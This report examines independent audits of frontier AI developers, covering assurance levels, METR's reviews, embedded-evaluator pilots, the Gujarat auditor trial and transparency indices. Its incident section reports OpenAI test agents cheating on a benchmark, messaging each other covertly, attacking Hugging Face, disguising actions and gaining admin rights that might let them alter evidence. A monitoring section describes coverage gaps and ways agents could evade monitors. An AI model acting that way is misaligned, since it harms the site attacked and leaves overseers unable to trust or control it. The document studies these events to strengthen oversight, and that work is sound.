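Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards, and announce whether each new model has reached them. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. To agree with that judgement, a reader has to accept both Anthropic's measurements of what the model can do and its view of how much help is enough to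 reach the threshold.

The public can see only Anthropic's conclusion and the results it chose to publish. Readers can check whether those results support the conclusion, but they can't repeat tests whose questions are private or see any results the company left out.

An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks putting its own questions to the model with the filters off. If it found no sign of the relevant abilities, that would be useful evidence, because Anthropic would not have chosen the questions. The auditor could still miss an ability that takes skill to elicit. It would also have to accept Anthropic's account of how the company ran its own tests.

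At AAL-2 the auditor would rerun some of those tests and read the logs and the record of the decision. Suppose a developer ran 12 weapons tests, got worrying results in two, and described only the other ten in its system card. The auditor would have a good chance of noticing, because the logs should list all 12. The auditor could also find out whether the tests finished before the decision, whether anyone had changed the threshold, and whether staff tested the same model that customers received. It would probably miss a test whose records someone had removed.

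An AAL-3 auditor would already be present when the company made the decision and could read the messages leading up to it. If Anthropic later trained the model further, the auditor's certificate would lapse until someone checked the new version. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider the possibility of forged records and hidden models, and would compare the logs with hardware evidence.

AAL-2 probably adds the most for a claim like this, because omitted results and a rushed decision are more likely than an elaborate forgery. At any level, an auditor and a developer could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model's help was enough to count, unless the threshold defines that amount precisely.

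### Reviewing a company's own argument

Outside evaluators have had some of the access that belongs to the higher levels, usually for short periods and on narrow questions. They often review a safety argument that the company has written. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that sabotage risk, the chance that a model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe, was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could judge what public readers were missing.

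METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted version. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe that depended substantially on the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

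METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic look more closely at evaluation awareness and at reasoning that hides misaligned aims. Someone with only the public report would have had trouble making these criticisms with the same confidence.

METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So even a reviewer with unredacted documents relied partly on evidence that anyone can see. That evidence doesn't exist for models that a company uses only internally, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

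Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR published separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3, 2026, and advised readers to consult the earlier review because it covered the report as METR first received it. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic argument, about the risk from models that automate AI research. Publishing both versions helps readers see the reviewer's opinion before the company made changes.

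These reviews all dealt with one company's documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. This access reduced portfolio blindness because METR could study the models the companies' own staff were using, whether or not the public had them.

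### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its side, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine those records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

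OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended to keep each agent isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat on them discovered they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

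The investigators inferred a likely motive from the chains of thought. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym expected. But they believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents were trying to fool.

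The incident shows two of the abstraction errors. Most of the agents on the board ran on a model that OpenAI used internally, so even a flawless audit of its public products would not have covered them. An auditor who examined each agent's isolated workspace separately could also have missed the shared store that connected them.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI to collect it. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation.

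OpenAI first planned a visit of two days. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts then, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like that could easily miss agents that had used the message board for other purposes. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and for the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the board. They revised the report substantially each time. (Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a phase of a project. It was the name of an agent.)

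To check how complete the new records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and that it captured a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. An auditor who depends on a company for data can use this kind of check to find out how much is missing.

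The agents also had reason to tamper with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised as something else, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but couldn't rule it out. Brundage and colleagues mostly worry about companies deceiving auditors, but here the AI systems under investigation might have deceived them without the company's knowledge.

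#### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person working full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could.

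The checks found serious mistakes. While preparing an early chart, one agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When a transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the agent analysing it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the analysis might have overstated how bad the behaviour was.

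Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because copies of it had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But nobody could have examined that much material in six days without AI. Their main findings, such as the existence of the message board and the rough number of agents on it, are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on excerpts that Sol chose.

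OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that while drafting and editing they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by the substance of what they wrote.

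### A three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI studying a different question. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for misbehaviour by the AI agents that work for its staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an attempt to find out how much of the agents' work the monitors covered, and whether agents could in principle disable or get around them.

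The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. In some respects this is more than the lowest AAL requires, although three weeks is a typical length for an audit at that level.

According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, an estimated 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, applies that range only to traffic through the internal Responses API, one of the channels by which software sends requests to OpenAI's models, and says it could be substantially wrong in either direction. For internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%.

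"Eligible" means only that the monitoring could cover the traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitors catch 80% of the misbehaviour in eligible traffic and that misbehaviour is equally common everywhere. If 75% to 94% of all the traffic is eligible, the monitors would catch about 60% to 75% of all misbehaviour. The share would be lower if agents could tell which channels had no monitor and preferred them. No outsider could have made even the rough estimate of 75% to 94% through a public interface, because it depends on the company's internal traffic and on how the company set up its monitors.

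The researchers also found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they haven't checked the fixes. They examined the system only as it stood through July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the results describe an earlier version.

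OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore have less information than readers of the Hugging Face report. Both organisations expect future evaluations to be more transparent. The exercise was a pilot for giving outsiders deep access, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

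### Secrets on both sides

Developers and evaluators both have information to protect. Developers want to keep their weights and training methods secret, and they fear that evaluators working on site could take proprietary information to a rival. Evaluators want to keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Some questions, such as those that test a model's knowledge of weapons, would also be dangerous if they leaked.

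In a private test, one side usually has to trust the other with its secrets, which is sometimes called the mutual privacy problem. The usual compromise protects the developer. During the pilot at OpenAI, somebody accompanied the two researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. A company that owns the device could in principle see everything an evaluator types on it.

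Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. A sealed machine of the kind used for hardware attestation could do this. In outline:

1. Both parties inspect the program that will run the test and check the machine's signed statement that it is running that program and nothing else.
2. The developer sends in encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. Each gives its key only to the sealed program.
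3. The program runs the model on the questions and marks the answers.
4. The machine releases the agreed result, such as an overall score, and deletes the rest.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this kind of audit using OpenMined's software framework, PySyft, on sealed NVIDIA chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use. Auditing a frontier model this way would require many machines working together, and physical tampering would remain a risk if the developer hosted them.

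If the machine releases only a single score, it reveals almost nothing about the weights or the questions, but the score doesn't help an evaluator understand why the model failed. Releasing the full answers would help much more, but it would also reveal more about the model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could read them and give the auditors a summary. Auditors who relied on a summary would depend on a model's judgement of what mattered, and that kind of judgement proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

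A sealed machine works best when both sides can agree on the whole test in advance, as they could with a fixed set of weapons questions. It would have been little use to Wijk and colleagues, because they worked out what data they needed as they went along and had to go back to OpenAI twice to get it.

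## Who sets the terms of an audit

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's systems at OpenAI's invitation, and the company negotiated what they could see and publish. An auditor can report truthfully under such terms and still give the public too favorable an impression of the company.

### How a truthful report can mislead

Suppose four honest auditors differ only in how strict they are. If the company can guess which is the most lenient and hires that one, the public gets a lenient verdict even though nobody lied. If strictness is normally distributed, the most lenient of four is on average about one standard deviation more lenient than a typical auditor. The best of several leaderboard scores tends to overstate a model's ability for the same reason.

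Payment can have a similar effect without anything resembling a bribe. Suppose a client rehires an auditor 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a critical one (hypothetical figures). An auditor whose reports are always favourable can expect ten audits in total, 1/(1 − 0.9), compared with two for an auditor whose reports are always critical.

An audit with a narrow scope can mislead readers who don't know its limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and said its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But the Institute couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Someone who knew only that the Institute had tested GPT-5.5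 might have assumed it had checked the safeguards customers received.

Developers have also controlled publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish freely, but need approval to publish results from testing before release. It also had the final say over which parts of their work went into its system cards. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The approved post included unflattering findings about Sol's cheating, so developers don't always use this power to suppress bad news. METR disclosed at the top of the post that it had needed OpenAI's approval.

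### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how auditors behave under different terms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to get a yearly environmental audit from a private auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

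They took 473 plants and randomly picked 233 for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the payment.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
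- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they had picked a passing number without taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%.

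Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the hiring of more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had a reason to clean up once the regulator was likely to get accurate reports. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment its general rule.

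Because the reforms were introduced together, the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The repeats were probably a strong deterrent. If technicians recheck one reading in five at random, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none will be rechecked.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too, since it isn't specific to chimney inspections. A central fund could pay them, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same test harness, so the developer would have to preserve both.

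Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, whereas an AI auditor often has to judge whether a model's behaviour is worrying enough to matter. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors with similar skills, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model from inside. They specialise, so random assignment might send interpretability researchers to inspect a company's release decisions.

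The plants also cleaned up because a regulator that could punish them read the reports. A critical report on an American AI developer may embarrass the company, but it usually has no automatic consequence.

The largest difference is access. A Gujarat auditor with the right instrument could measure chimney emissions, but an auditor of a frontier developer depends on the developer for nearly all the evidence. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't change that. The company can also decline to invite evaluators back, even if they take no fee. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted thinking about this as they wrote.

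### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". This was a large promise, because ordinary employees can search internal documents and ask colleagues about recent problems.

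The case for embedded evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might cause harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't assess by questioning the model. Apollo sells expertise in this area and has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident supports it.

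OpenAI was the first to set out terms, publishing on September 22 four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is standard practice for security flaws because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a careless decision can't be patched, so delaying a finding about one mostly gives the company time to prepare its response.

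Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Unlike most safety nonprofits, Accenture has the staff for a large inspection, but it is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A harsh report on Anthropic could hurt a product that Accenture helps sell.

Financial auditing has faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. No equivalent rule stops Anthropic from choosing Accenture as an auditor. Their partnership doesn't show that Accenture would soften a finding,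 but readers would have to take its independence on trust, and an audit is supposed to remove that need.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The terms of the assessments differ a good deal. The table draws on the organisations' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on OpenAI's description as Mowshowitz quotes it.

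| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | What OpenAI can redact | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months, with six people | Authorised employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess and how redactions affected it |
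| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, was still under negotiation | First of two planned assessments | Not among the items OpenAI lists for METR | Confidential information | Its findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Researchers who can provide context | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results for released models only |
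| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with interpretability tools | Continuing collaboration | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR can choose what to look for within the one run it studies, and can sample intermediate versions of the model. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something less expansive. According to Mother Jones, METR's proposal said independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

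Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Its work may make the models safer without giving the public much information about them.

Transluce published the most complete account of the terms it works under. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI has, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

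Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This condition is easy to meet, and it is useful because refusing access can hurt OpenAI's reputation if readers learn about it.

The rule about internal models is more damaging. If OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in its released models but missed it in its newest internal one, Transluce could publish the first result but would have to withhold the second. Its report could be accurate and still reassure readers, because it would omit the model on which the tests failed.

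The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. Transluce describes the committee as independent. The committee can act on findings that the public never reads, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so outsiders still have to trust somebody at OpenAI to respond.

### Repeating what an employee said

Apollo's strictest condition is that it can't publish information from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

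Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to that, or look for the gap in the monitoring logs. If the logs show it, Apollo can report the gap, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

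The rule is defensible because engineers misremember things and may know only part of the story, and because an official statement is harder for the company to disown later than an informal remark. But some of the most important information about a company's conduct, such as whether a manager told staff to hurry, exists only in people's memories, and OpenAI can block publication of those claims by saying nothing.

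If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations must go on record. An employee would be taking a risk by telling Apollo an embarrassing story. California's whistleblower rules let employees report some dangers, but they protect reports to particular recipients and don't give Apollo a source.

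OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, because unfavourable information is often sensitive for other reasons too. For example, a transcript of a model breaking out of its test environment would embarrass the company and might also help an attacker repeat the breakout.

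### "Employee-like" access

None of the four assessors has access close to an employee's, and Transluce said so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor had access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought the partners credible. His main objection was that the pilots don't give evaluators the employee-level access Altman had pledged. For example, he noted that no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

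OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access is deeper than almost any outsider has had, but less than Altman promised.

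By early December the disagreement involved one of the assessors, Apollo. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of treating the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Infobae. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He also said he was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

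The two accounts sound further apart than they are. Chen confirmed that the access centred on one reinforcement learning run, and the two men disagree about whether that run is the starting point or the limit of the access. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

The difference matters because one of the four claims Apollo set out to check is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and records of a training run can't settle that. Another is that strong tests don't bring subversion out, a result that would be more convincing if the tests covered several models. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

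Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past work, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that can decline publicly has some protection against lending its name to a weak test. But a refusal only helps readers who see it, and a company could still truthfully announce that Apollo had spent four months in its offices without mentioning the refusal.

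### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the investigators.

According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. A company can have good reasons to enforce rules about sharing information, since staff who work with outsiders handle trade secrets and unpatched vulnerabilities. A helpful purpose doesn't entitle them to share whatever they like.

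Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He recalled that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three researchers argued that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

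These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and also be right that OpenAI retreated from its promise. An outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. Fair or not, the dismissals may discourage candour. An employee on the approved list now knows that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs over what they shared, and may decide to answer only the question asked.

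### Who pays the evaluators

None of the incentives in the Gujarat trial is easy to map onto these four organisations, because they earn their living in different ways.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR, also a nonprofit, relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Even well-funded evaluators accept help from developers, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they used free credits from OpenAI.

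Goodfire has investors to satisfy, including Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which took part in its $50 million funding round in 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Because OpenAI is a possible buyer, it is awkward for Goodfire to assess it independently.

Apollo sells a product called Watcher alongside its research. AI developers and the businesses that use their models are natural customers for such tools, so Apollo has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its public quarrel with OpenAI suggests that this hasn't stopped it from disagreeing with developers openly.

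Disclosure helps readers judge these ties. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But neither changes who selects the evaluator. In Gujarat, everybody knew that the plants paid their auditors, yet the false reports continued until someone other than the plants paid them.

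### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The pilots are based partly on a political agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

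The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could choose a friendly auditor with a narrow brief and still claim to have complied. The accord is easier to meet than Altman's promise, and OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the promise in its announcement.

A law can require an audit without ensuring that it is independent. California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of frontier developers from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53, the narrower law that followed, doesn't require audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits would ensure regular review, but a frontier developer can release several models in a year, and today's models will be long out of date by 2028.

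Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. Developers would have had a good reason to seek certification, but those able to choose between certifiers might have picked the least demanding, so the scheme would have depended on how closely the state supervised the certifiers. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

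Companies that sign the safety chapter of Europe's Code of Practice agree to have independent outsiders of their choosing evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions. For example, a company may be exempt if it searches properly and can't find a qualified evaluator.

The European Union has stricter rules for the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, these companies must have an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold them related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit them for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The company still picks and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, but it can't limit the auditor to speaking with employees on an approved list.

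Audit requirements also need somebody to enforce them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Many of the others may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

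A lawsuit can uncover more than an invited audit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including people who aren't on OpenAI's approved list. OpenAI can keep trade secrets from the case out of public view only if the judge agrees.

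## How the gap has changed over time

Measuring the gap over time would require yearly figures for how much developers know, how much of it they disclose, and how much outsiders can check. Only the developers could supply the figure for what they know. Researchers have scored disclosure since 2023. Chaudhury's and Mahule's studies of published claims are relevant to how much outsiders can check, but each was done only once.

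The information gap can widen even as developers disclose more. Suppose a developer knows 100 facts that matter to outsiders and publishes 40 of them. A year later it knows 200 and publishes 60, so the number of unpublished facts has risen from 60 to 140. Developers' knowledge has probably grown quickly since 2023, because they have more users, run more tests and use unreleased models for more of their own work. If so, a flat disclosure score would mean that the gap was widening.

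### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities produce the main yearly measure of disclosure by scoring companies that make foundation models, a broad category that includes frontier models and many smaller ones. The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) scored 14 the following May, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13.

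The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators about a company's flagship model, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and known risks, and 36 concern how people use it and the consequences of that use. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it discloses the amount of computing used in the final training run.

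The researchers invite each company to write a report that addresses every indicator. In 2025 they searched public documents themselves for six companies that didn't write one, with help from an AI agent built on Claude 4. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

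A company earns a point when its disclosure is specific enough, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. A high score doesn't mean the model is good either, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Both the rise and the fall resulted largely from how the researchers compiled the index, so the scores are not reliable evidence that transparency improved sharply and then collapsed.

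#### The rise in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators, but the answers came from different sources. In 2023 the researchers searched the web, while in 2024 the companies wrote reports, which could include facts they had never published. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that this new information added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, or 7 points above 2023.

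Outsiders benefited because the new facts became public. For example, Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, revealed how much computing and electricity it had used for training. But much of the improvement happened because researchers asked for it, and it was very uneven. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

#### The fall in 2025

The first of three changes before the 2025 edition was to the test. Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for loosely describing several capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that ask for the top five data sources instead of all of them.

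Companies also took less part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before. One company explained that its team was too busy. This matters for the scores, because companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. (Secretive companies may also be the least willing to write reports, so the missing reports don't explain the whole difference.)

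Finally, the researchers scored a different set of companies. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Looking only at the nine companies with scores in both years removes the last of these problems.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
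| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
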